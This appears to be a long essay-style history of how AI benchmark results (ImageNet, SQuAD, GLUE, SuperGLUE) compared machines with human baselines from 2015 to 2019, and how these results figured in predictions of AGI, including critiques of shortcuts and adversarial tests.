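In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Many experts had expected such a result to take about another ten years. In March 2016 it also beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

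In the lecture, Hassabis argued that general-purpose learning had done what Deep Blue's programmers did by hand. He did not mention ImageNet or any other vision score. He thought deep learning would need other components, such as memory, and put human-level AGI "decades away". DeepMind had been pursuing AGI since 2010, so neither the vision scores nor the games can explain why it chose that goal, though they could explain why other people began to take the company seriously. Andrew Ng, who had co-organised an early workshop on human-level AI, later argued in *AGI Progress Report* that AlphaGo and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson had led some people to think AI was stronger than it was.

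### OpenAI moves from "human-level AI" to AGI

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015, one day after ImageNet published ResNet's error of 3.57%. Sutskever, its research director, was one of the three researchers behind AlexNet. Karpathy, a founding member, had provided the human baseline that ResNet had just beaten. OpenAI had unusually good reason to mention a super-human score on ImageNet, but its founding statement does not mention one.

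Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the statement, began by noting that people had once expected solving chess and similar tasks to reveal how to build human-level intelligence, but each solution had turned out to be much less general than they hoped. Deep learning seemed different to them because researchers could design one kind of network that took on very different functions depending on its training data, instead of writing a new algorithm for every problem. It had also produced outstanding results in object recognition, translation and speech. Brockman and Sutskever still called the systems of the day "impressive but narrow". They expected the limits to keep shrinking, perhaps until machines matched people on nearly every intellectual task, but said the field's surprising history made the date hard to predict.

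OpenAI's founding statement refers to "human-level AI" and "digital intelligence" but doesn't use the term AGI. Willison, who traced the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings, found "digital intelligence" there in 2016 too. This changed with the April 2018 charter, in which OpenAI committed to trying to build AGI directly and safely. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, for example one with a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described this as "all-in on AGI". The charter cites no benchmark or game as evidence, and OpenAI called the timeline uncertain.

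OpenAI gave its clearest explanation a year later, when it set up a company to raise more capital. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that deep learning had produced steady progress in many domains since 2012 with a small, simple set of tools, and that this made it reasonable to start taking AGI seriously. AlexNet came out in 2012, with a top-5 error of 16.4%, more than three times Karpathy's. They were presumably impressed by the size of that improvement and by the similar improvements that followed elsewhere. A super-human score on ImageNet can't have impressed them in 2012, because machines didn't reach one until three years later.

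### The human line on the ImageNet chart

Some online commenters interpreted Microsoft's 4.94% error rate cautiously in February 2015. One concluded that deep learning would now need harder problems, perhaps video. Another pointed out that the human figure came from a fairly informal experiment and was one person's score. By 2018, policy documents included the comparison with humans, largely without these caveats.

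*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) assessed how criminals and governments might misuse AI over the following five years. Its chapter on capabilities charts ImageNet results with a dashed line for human performance. It reports that the best systems had improved from about 70% accuracy to 98%, better than a "human benchmark" of 95%. The 95% is evidently Karpathy's 5.1% error converted to accuracy and rounded. The paper does not mention that this figure came from one person's performance, or that a system gets five guesses at each image.

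*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presented a chart of ImageNet results alongside realistic synthetic faces and progress at Atari, Go and the video game Dota 2. It described the techniques behind all this as "often quite general purpose". It concluded that nobody should be surprised if AI soon became competent at more tasks that matter for security, but it did not use the chart to predict AGI.

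Brundage and colleagues also raised an objection to their own evidence: researchers often study a task because it looks tractable. Suppose people use their intelligence for 1,000 kinds of tasks, and machines are improving quickly at 50 of them. Researchers will tend to build benchmarks for those 50, since few people enter a benchmark on which nobody makes progress. A chart of the popular benchmarks would then show rapid improvement nearly everywhere, even though machines had barely improved at the other 950 tasks. Brundage and colleagues noted that much of robotics had changed far less dramatically.

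In April 2018 Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director and one of Brundage's co-authors, told a US House subcommittee that accuracy on ImageNet had risen from around 85% to 98% in five years, passing "the performance of humans that evaluate themselves on this task" (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018). He then listed advances in speech recognition and in computer-generated images, audio and video. Because all of these advances relied on "the same essential machinery", he inferred that progress would, if anything, accelerate. He also warned that the systems made mistakes that seemed alien to their developers.

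Clark's argument doesn't depend on the human comparison. If one method keeps working on new problems, that is some reason to expect it to work on further ones, whether or not it has beaten Karpathy on any of them. The comparison mainly helped non-specialists grasp the progress, since few members of Congress would know whether 98% on ImageNet was good.

### Sutskever's case for near-term AGI

On 9 November 2018 Sutskever gave a keynote at the AI Frontiers Conference that went further than anything OpenAI had published. According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018), he said that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress in the field and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". Deep learning, he argued, had repeatedly broken through barriers that people thought insurmountable. Synced lists his evidence:

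- The error rate on ImageNet fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016.
- English-to-French translation improved from 37 to 45 between 2014 and 2018 on BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones.
- Networks could generate convincing, varied images.
- Machines could beat professional players at Go, Atari games and Dota 2.
- The computing power used to train the largest networks had grown more than 300,000-fold in six years, which works out at a doubling about every four months.

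In Synced's account, the ImageNet figures come first, presented as a trend. The account includes no human score from Sutskever for images or translation, and mentions people only as losing at games. Sutskever also acknowledged open problems, including reasoning, abstraction and robustness, and offered no guarantee.

"Near term" and "serious possibility" can be read in many ways. In an interview published by Voices in AI (2019) the following April, Sutskever said that computers would eventually match or exceed people in every way, and that this might take "tens of years, it's unknown". It seems fairest to read his talk as a claim that nobody could safely rule out early AGI, a much weaker claim than a forecast of it.

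The main texts of these years use different evidence:

| Text | Vision | Games | One method for many tasks | Timing of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, founding statement, 2015 | Object recognition, no score | Chess, as a warning | Yes | Hard to predict |
| Hassabis, Oxford lecture, 2016 | No | Atari, Go | Yes | Decades away |
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | 98%, against 95% for people | Atari, Go, Dota 2 and others | Yes | Cite a survey: probably within 50 years |
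| OpenAI, charter, April 2018 | No | No | No | Uncertain |
| Clark, testimony, April 2018 | 98%, above people | Dota 2 | Yes | No date |
| Sutskever's talk, November 2018 | Error from 26% to 3.1% | Atari, Go, Dota 2 | Yes | Near term is a serious possibility |

Only the two policy documents compare a vision score with a human one, and neither uses the comparison to argue that AGI is near. Every text except the charter, which offers no technical evidence, appeals to one method that works on many tasks. That argument depended on ImageNet, where deep learning first won by a large margin, but it depended more on the improvement than on the victory over Karpathy. The games are not a fully separate cause, since DQN and AlphaGo both relied on deep networks. People also don't always cite what persuaded them. A researcher impressed by the ImageNet result in 2015 might well have chosen the more famous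 Go match as an example in 2018.

### What machine-learning researchers expected in 2016

If the ImageNet result or AlphaGo had convinced the wider field that AGI was near, a survey in mid-2016 should have shown it. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran one between 3 May and 28 June 2016, some weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to all 1,634 authors they could contact from two 2015 machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, and 352 replied. The invitation didn't mention the subject, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views.

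Most respondents answered questions about high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues defined this more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10% chance of reaching that point within 9 years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061.

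Other respondents were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so this should happen no later than the first milestone. Yet the average curve took 122 years to reach 50%, 77 years longer than when the question was about tasks.

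The form of the question also mattered. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, such as 50%, and others for the chance after a given number of years. Both answers give points on the same curve, but people who had to name a year gave earlier forecasts. The paper's regression implies dates roughly 30% nearer. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so their dates may be early for that reason alone.

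The answers also varied with where people had studied. Those with a first degree from an Asian university gave a 50% date 30 years away, and those with one from North America 74 years. Yet respondents from Asia put the automation of the AI researcher's job 109 years away, although a machine that can do every task can do AI research. It seems unlikely that many respondents had a worked-out view of when AGI would arrive. More than a quarter said they had thought about the question only "a little", and another 6% "very little".

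Sixty-seven percent of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first. The median career was six years long, so many were comparing the years just before and just after AlexNet's influence spread. Respondents still gave a 50% date about ten years later than the most-cited authors had in 2013. The stricter definition or the different sample could account for that difference, so the two surveys can't show whether opinion moved, but they give no sign of a rush towards early dates.

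In both surveys, however, respondents gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within only about nine or ten years. Anyone who believes that should presumably call AGI within a decade a serious possibility, which is all Sutskever claimed in 2018. *Thoughts on short timelines* notes that researchers gave early AGI a real probability in surveys, while the predominant opinion in conversation was to dismiss it confidently. Sutskever's talk was unusual mainly because he treated such odds as important.

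### What the doubters accepted

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was probably the most visible critic. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he accepted that deep learning had made considerable progress in speech recognition, image recognition and games, and that it excelled at sorting inputs into a limited number of categories when it had plenty of data and the test data resembled the training data. ImageNet met those conditions, with about a thousand training images for each of its thousand categories. But he objected to treating success on such tasks as progress towards a general solution.

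Most of his ten criticisms come back to one problem, that neural networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them. He had shown this in 1997 with much smaller networks, which he trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones. The networks copied new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, returning 14 (1110 in binary) when given 15 (1111). A person would see at once that the rule is to copy the input, but the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place, because every even number in binary ends in 0.

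Marcus thought the Atari program had the same weakness. Hassabis saw it as having discovered a tunnel, but Marcus replied that it had no concept of a tunnel or a wall and had learned only what to do in very specific situations. He cited tests by the company Vicarious on A3C, a more efficient successor to DQN. A3C failed at Breakout when the testers moved the bat to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus also pointed out that DQN learned each game separately, so nothing it learned from one helped with the next. DeepMind did not have to reprogram its system for every game, as Deep Blue's makers would have had to, but it did have to retrain the system each time.

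Marcus also objected to predictions that moved too quickly from perception to thought in general. In 2016 Ng had suggested that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Marcus answered that people understand sentences in less than a second and machines did not. He listed questions he considered essentially outside deep learning's scope, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Later language models, which also use deep learning, answer such questions easily, so he was wrong about at least some of the limits.

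Deep-learning researchers reacted to Gary Marcus's critique within 72 hours, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). But Marcus could quote prominent researchers in the field who shared some of his doubts. François Chollet, then at Google, had written in December 2017 that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory". Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of AlexNet, had said he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights during training. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compared Marcus's survey to that of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised an earlier generation of AI in the 1970s.

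Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several and combine it with systems that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. He also proposed harder tests, for which a large set of labelled examples would be little help. In one, a machine would watch an arbitrary video and answer open-ended questions about the characters' motives. In another, a robot would assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions. A third would test whether a machine that had learned one shooting game picked up a different one faster.

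## Speech, reading comprehension and GLUE: language systems pass the human score, 2016–2019

Microsoft had already claimed human-level accuracy at transcribing speech when Marcus objected in 2018 that machines did not understand sentences. By mid-2019, companies and universities had reported scores at or above the human level for translating news, answering questions about a paragraph, and GLUE's nine sentence tasks. Two people who understand a text equally well may still transcribe it, translate it or answer a question about it in different words, so a human score on a language test depends partly on how closely people agree about wording. ImageNet had the same problem to a smaller degree.

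### Parity in speech and translation

Microsoft tested its speech system on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. To get a human score, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm "without further comment". One transcriber typed out each recording and another corrected it. Their word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, was 5.9% on calls between strangers and 11.3% on calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had 5.8% and 11.0%. IBM thought the human figures looked high and paid for its own test, in which three transcribers listened to each recording three or four times and a fourth checked their work. The best of the three reached 5.1% and 6.8%, according to Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational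 Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Neither company's system matched those scores, and both were far behind on calls between friends and relatives. Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the strangers' calls appear in the training recordings, so the systems had been trained on their voices. Human transcribers also produced the reference transcripts used for scoring, because conversational speech has no other ground truth, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes.

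A translation test can't rely on an answer key, since a sentence has many good translations. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, therefore defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowdworkers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with an English version, and rated its accuracy on a slider from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translators 68.5. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed the same translations side by side to professional translators. When these judges compared single sentences for accuracy, they preferred the human version in 86 of the 189 cases where they had a preference, which is not significantly different from half. When they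 compared whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178, a significant majority. In an article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine, which translated each sentence separately, used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". A judge who sees one sentence can't notice such inconsistency, which may explain the difference. Other judges, who saw only the English and compared its style, preferred the human version even for single sentences, in 106 of 172 cases. The experiment was small, with four judges for accuracy and four for style, who often disagreed, but its results still limit Microsoft's parity to the accuracy of isolated sentences.

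Both Microsoft papers begin by listing earlier human-level results. Xiong and colleagues mention chess and Go. Hassan and colleagues mention Go, ImageNet and the speech result, although IBM had disputed the speech result a year before. Someone who read only the latest paper would have seen a steady series of successes without the conditions attached to each.

### SQuAD and its human baseline

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, had crowdworkers write 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity". A worker asked what causes precipitation to fall, and highlighted "gravity". To answer correctly, a reader has to realise that "under" introduces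 a cause here. Every answer is a run of words from the paragraph, so a system never has to write its own. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 questions by hand and found that only 13.6% required combining several sentences.

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to one of the reference answers, apart from punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose that a worker highlights "monsoon trough" and the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough". The exact match score is zero. For F1, all of the worker's words are in the reference answer (a precision of 1), but they make up only two of its four words once "the" is left out (a recall of 0.5):

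$$F_1=\frac{2\times 1\times 0.5}{1+0.5}\approx 0.67$$

At least three workers answered every test question. Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated a human score by marking the second worker's answer against the others' answers, as if a system had submitted it. On the first version of the test, the human score was 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. They noted that in most mismatches, as in the monsoon example, people disagreed about inessential words rather than the answer.

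This method favours machines, as some invented numbers show. Suppose every question has two sensible answers, a short phrase and a longer one that contains it, and each worker independently highlights the short one 70% of the time. Nobody misunderstands anything. The second worker still fails to match either of the other two in these cases:

- The second worker chose the short phrase and both others the long one: 0.7 × 0.3², or 6.3%.
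- The second worker chose the long phrase and both others the short one: 0.3 × 0.7², or 14.7%.

The human score is therefore 79%. A system trained on thousands of examples learns that people usually prefer the short phrase and chooses it every time. It fails only when both reference workers chose the long one, which happens 9% of the time, so it scores 91%. Its 12-point lead over the human score comes entirely from choosing consistently.

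*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the human scores on SQuAD 1.1, the revised version of the test, as 82.304% exact match and 91.221% F1. The nine-point gap suggests that many of the human answers marked wrong partly overlapped with the reference answers. The workers also had little reason to be careful. Rajpurkar and colleagues recommended a pace of five questions in two minutes and paid $9 an hour, which comes to 24 seconds and 6 cents per answer. Declerck and colleagues later judged that the score probably underestimates human performance. But a different method can also produce a lower figure. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, reports a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD, when the official figure was 90.5%.

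### January 2018

On 11 January 2018 a system from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44% exact match on SQuAD. It beat the human score by 0.136 percentage points, or about 14 questions in a test of roughly 10,000. A Microsoft system scored 82.650%, a result that became final a day later. Alibaba's lead over the human score was on exact match, the measure on which people lose the most points for their choice of words.

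Alibaba Cloud quoted the company's chief language scientist, Luo Si, on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". The story was reported worldwide, under headlines such as Bloomberg's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). In the Mercury News article *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test*, Lee (2018) put the result in a sequence with chess and Go, and added, "The robots are coming." Like the Microsoft papers, the article presented a narrow score as the next step in a general advance.

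British fact-checkers rejected the claim within two weeks. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) quotes one of SQuAD's creators as saying that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder". It also quotes Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, who explained that the human evaluation was meant to assess the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities. In one of Full Fact's examples, three workers answered a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament. One answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". All three had understood the paragraph, but their disagreement lowered the human score.

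### A distracting sentence

There was also experimental evidence, published six months before the headlines, that a high score on SQuAD did not require much understanding. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but had nothing to do with the answer. They made these sentences in four steps:

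1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign television.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
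4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer.

One of the original paragraphs mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Jia and Liang added a sentence saying that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A leading system had correctly named Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but it answered "Jeff Dean" once the sentence was added.

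Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. For this test, Jia and Liang tried up to five versions of the added sentence on each system and kept the one that lowered its score the most. This method lowers people's scores too, since a person who slips on 4% of items will slip at least once in five tries on 18% of them, even if the added sentences have no effect. In a fairer test, with one version picked at random, people's F1 fell by 3.4 points, from 92.6% to 89.2%. The sixteen systems averaged 46.6% in that test, a drop of about 29 points.

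Jia and Liang also used a search program to assemble ten-word gibberish strings from common words and words in the question. Adding these strings to the passages reduced the average F1 of four systems from 75.7% to 6.7%. Jia and Liang concluded that the systems had trouble distinguishing a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

The systems in this experiment were older and weaker than the ones that beat the human score in January 2018, so we can't infer from its results how badly Alibaba's system would have done. But the results show that a system could score about 75% on SQuAD largely by matching words, and that the ordinary test set would not reveal this.

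Later systems clearly passed the human score on both measures. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) reports 85.1% exact match and 91.8% F1 for a single BERT network, and 89.9% and 95.1% for XLNet itself. In 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, a harder version in which some questions have no answer in the paragraph and the system has to recognise this. By May 2019, systems built on BERT were very close to the human score on this version.

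### GLUE's nine tasks

SQuAD is a single task, and a system could do well on it by learning the habits of one group of crowdworkers. GLUE was a more serious attempt to measure general language ability. Wang and colleagues chose nine existing tasks from different kinds of text, some with very little training data. They expected that a system would need to carry knowledge from one task to another to do well on all of them. The table describes each task and shows how people, BERT and an early version of Microsoft's MT-DNN scored, using the figures that Nangia and Bowman collected in May 2019. Where GLUE uses two measures for a task, the table gives their average.

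| Task | What the system must decide | Training examples | People | BERT | MT-DNN, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review favourable? | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 83.6 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
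| QQP | Do two questions from Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | 70.0 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | 108,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | Does a sentence still follow when a noun replaces its pronoun? | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
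| Average | | | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 |

The CoLA figures look low because they are correlations, on a scale where guessing scores 0, and not percentages of right answers.

QNLI is built from SQuAD. It pairs a question with one sentence from the accompanying paragraph, and the system must classify whether that sentence contains the answer. For the question about what makes precipitation fall, the correct response would be yes for the sentence that mentions gravity and no for the sentence in the same paragraph that defines "showers".

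In RTE the system reads a short text and a second sentence, and decides whether the text implies the sentence. In one example, the text reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and the second sentence says that Christopher Reeve had an accident. Many readers know that he did, but the text doesn't mention it, so the right answer is no.

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about pronouns. In the best-known one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know something about councilmen and demonstrators. To fit such puzzles into GLUE, Wang and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and asked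 whether the resulting sentence follows from the original. In the test set the right answer is "no" 65% of the time, so a system that always says no scores 65.1, the same score BERT got.

### Twenty examples against 393,000

Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers, who voted in groups of five, had practised on only 20 items per task, while models had 393,000 training examples for MNLI alone. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on at most 500 examples per task, its GLUE average fell from 80.5 to 68.5. Its MNLI score fell from about 86 to 62, 30 points below the crowdworkers' score.

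This comparison isn't entirely fair to BERT either. The crowdworkers had decades of experience with English and used the practice items mostly to find out what the task was. BERT's pretraining covered Wikipedia and a large collection of books, but it couldn't follow written instructions, so it had to learn from the examples both what the question was and how to answer it. Still, the result shows that the published BERT scores depended on large labelled training sets, which aren't available for most of the things people do with language.

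Nangia and Bowman also looked separately at the items on which all five workers agreed. On these, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. They took this as a sign that unclear instructions had lowered the workers' scores. But part of the increase comes from selecting items that people find easy. If five workers are each right 90% of the time on a two-choice task, and their errors are independent, they will all agree on only 59% of items and will be right on practically all of those.

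It seems more telling that people did not score 100 on the unanimous items. On the Quora questions where all five people agreed, their F1 was 74.1 and BERT's was 78.0. When five people independently give the same answer and the official label disagrees, the label is at least as likely to be wrong as the people are.

### The crossing, June and July 2019

OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 on GLUE in 2018, and BERT raised that to about 80. Microsoft's researchers then built MT-DNN by training BERT on many tasks together, rather than fine-tuning a separate copy for each task, so that a task with few examples could benefit from a related task with many. RTE has only 2,500 examples, but MNLI is nearly the same task and has 393,000. MT-DNN scored 85.1 on RTE, 15 points more than BERT. Its GLUE average of 83.9 was the best on record when Nangia and Bowman made their comparison on 24 May 2019.

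Microsoft (2019) announced that a new version of MT-DNN had reached 87.6 on GLUE on 6 June, 13 days after Nangia and Bowman's comparison appeared. This was half a point above the human score. Microsoft called the result a milestone towards understanding natural language, and accurately described the human score as a conservative estimate.

Most of the final jump came from WNLI, the smallest of the nine tasks, on which the new version scored 89.0. Because GLUE's average gives every task the same weight, the effect of this on the total is easy to work out:

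$$\frac{89.0-65.1}{9}\approx 2.7$$

Microsoft's MT-DNN beat the human score by 0.5 points. If it had kept answering "no" to every WNLI item, its average would have been about 84.9, well below the human score.

WNLI's test set has only 146 items. Raising the score from 65.1 to 89.0 took 35 more right answers, from 95 to 130, and added 2.7 points to the GLUE average. The same gain from MNLI, which has 20,000 test items, would have taken about 4,800 more right answers. The half-point lead corresponds to seven WNLI answers.

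Accounts differ on how MT-DNN made this gain. Microsoft credited a new model that compares the meaning of the pronoun with the meaning of each noun it might refer to. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) attributes recent progress on WNLI, including that of MT-DNN's developers, to a "heuristic data augmentation scheme", which uses a rule of thumb to produce extra training examples automatically. The two accounts may well describe different parts of one system. Either way, a method for one type of pronoun puzzle raised a score that people read as a measure of general language understanding.

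MT-DNN also benefited from the Quora task, where its May version already outscored people by 11.2 points, worth 1.2 points on the GLUE average. Nangia and Bowman had been unable to write instructions for this task that matched its labels. MT-DNN needed both the WNLI method and the Quora labels to pass the human score in June.

By early July XLNet had raised the record to 88.4, 1.3 points above the human score. The best machine score on WNLI had by then risen from 65.1 to 90.4, which added 2.8 points to the average, again more than the lead. Machines scored higher than people on four of the nine tasks and lower on the other five, including the two that test most directly whether one text follows from another. They trailed by about seven points on RTE and by less on MNLI.

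XLNet nonetheless improved on BERT's method. BERT learns by filling in blanks, each one separately. Given a sentence about New York with both words of the name missing, BERT predicts "New" and "York" independently from the rest of the sentence, so it never learns from that example that "New" makes "York" likely. XLNet predicts the missing words one after another in a random order, so when "New" comes first, it can use that word to predict "York". Yang and colleagues first trained both kinds of network on the same 13 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. XLNet did better on every task they tried, by 7.2 points on RTE and 1.1 on MNLI. For the version they entered in the competition, they added another 145 gigabytes of text, mostly from the web, and trained it for five and a half days on 512 of Google's specialised chips.

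Like the ImageNet records of 2015, the GLUE entries combined the answers of several networks. For GLUE, unlike ImageNet, the human score also came from a vote.

The arithmetic about WNLI stopped mattering as later systems improved. When Declerck and colleagues checked in 2023, the human baseline had fallen to 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard. Fixing a few labels or finding better-trained crowdworkers would probably not have kept people ahead for long. The more serious doubt is about what the systems had learned in order to get these scores.

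### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern in the data that lets a system answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Jia and Liang had found one in SQuAD, where systems looked for sentences that shared words with the question. GLUE's tasks had others. For example, an early release of QNLI had a flaw that let systems solve an easier problem than intended, and Wang and colleagues had to replace that release.

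Inference tasks such as MNLI are especially prone to shortcuts because of how researchers make them. A crowdworker reads a sentence and writes others that the first one implies, contradicts or leaves open. People in a hurry fall into habits of wording, some of which reveal the label. Researchers test for this by training a simple program that is given only the second sentence of each pair. The program can't compare the two sentences, so if it does better than chance, the wording of the second must contain clues to the label.

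*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), by Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen, examined a shortcut that does use both sentences. In MNLI, when all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, the first usually implies the second, so a system could learn that rule and ignore word order. McCoy and his colleagues built a test set called HANS in which the rule often fails. "The teacher thanked the pilot" has the same words as "The pilot thanked the teacher" but doesn't imply it. "The judge near the lawyers smiled" contains the words "the lawyers smiled" in that order, but the lawyers may not have smiled. Systems trained on MNLI, including BERT, did well on MNLI's own test items but failed on the HANS items where the rule fails, because they mostly answered that the first sentence implied the second.

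A system that uses word overlap to judge whether one sentence implies another makes mistakes that no careful English speaker would make, but they hardly affect its benchmark score. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 test pairs have complete word overlap, and that in 190 of these the first sentence does imply the second. The system gets the other 10 wrong and loses one percentage point, which it can easily make up by learning the annotators' habits in other pairs. On a test made up only of misleading pairs, the same system would score zero.

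This also explains how BERT could score within a few points of people on MNLI and still lack a reliable grasp of something as basic as who did what to whom. The test and training items came from the same crowdworkers following the same instructions, so a rule that worked in training also worked in the test, even if it had nothing to do with meaning.

GLUE's makers anticipated this and included a set of 1,100 hand-made inference examples that did not count towards the average. They wrote the examples as pairs of sentences with nearly identical wording, so that word overlap would help little, and checked that a program that saw only the second sentence did no better than chance. On a scale where chance is about 0 and perfection is 1, six language researchers averaged 0.80. When the leading systems passed the human average on GLUE in the summer of 2019, the best score on the hand-made set was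 0.42. This gap overstates how far machines were behind on ordinary text, because the examples were deliberately difficult and the people were experts, unlike the crowdworkers whose answers produced the human score of 87.1 on GLUE.

On some types of example the systems did worse than chance, which means they were following a rule that led to wrong answers. One such type involves negation. If someone has set a meeting time, then someone has considered it. Negating both statements reverses the implication: if nobody has considered a time, then nobody has set it, but people may have considered a time that nobody has set. A system that has learned how "set" and "considered" are related, but does not account for the effect of "not", will get both directions wrong.

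## SuperGLUE and the audit of its human baseline, 2019–2023

Wang and colleagues, who had made GLUE, launched a replacement called SuperGLUE in May 2019, a few weeks before Microsoft's MT-DNN passed GLUE's human baseline. They concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress well, though they thought machines were still far from understanding language in general. They designed SuperGLUE as a harder test of the same kind, again with a single average score, and expected that real progress on it would take "substantive innovations" in machine learning.

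### Tasks that people could do and BERT could not

Wang and colleagues publicly invited researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. A task qualified only if the best systems of the day couldn't do it but most college-educated English speakers could. It also needed answers that a program could mark reliably, which ruled out some tasks that involve writing. Wang and colleagues then tested the remaining candidates on BERT and on crowdworkers, and dropped any on which BERT scored too high or people scored too low.

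BERT beat people on some of the tasks that Wang and colleagues dropped when choosing tasks for SuperGLUE. On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences made of nearly the same words mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and crowdworkers scored 84%. BERT also narrowly beat people at spotting insincere questions on Quora. Wang and colleagues even dropped a task on which people led by six points, because they wanted a larger gap.

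The gap of nearly 20 points between people and BERT at SuperGLUE's launch overstates how far machines trailed people on language tasks in general, because SuperGLUE's creators chose tasks on which machines were behind. The gap would have been smaller if they had kept every task they tried. Brundage and colleagues had worried about the opposite bias, that researchers choose tasks on which machines make progress.

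Eight tasks remained, two of them from GLUE. One of the new tasks, COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), is to choose the more likely of two causes or effects of an event. In Microsoft's example, a child became immune to a disease, and the two possible causes are that he avoided exposure to it or that he received the vaccine. Both alternatives mention the disease, so matching words doesn't help, and the reader has to know what vaccines do. COPA has only 400 training examples.

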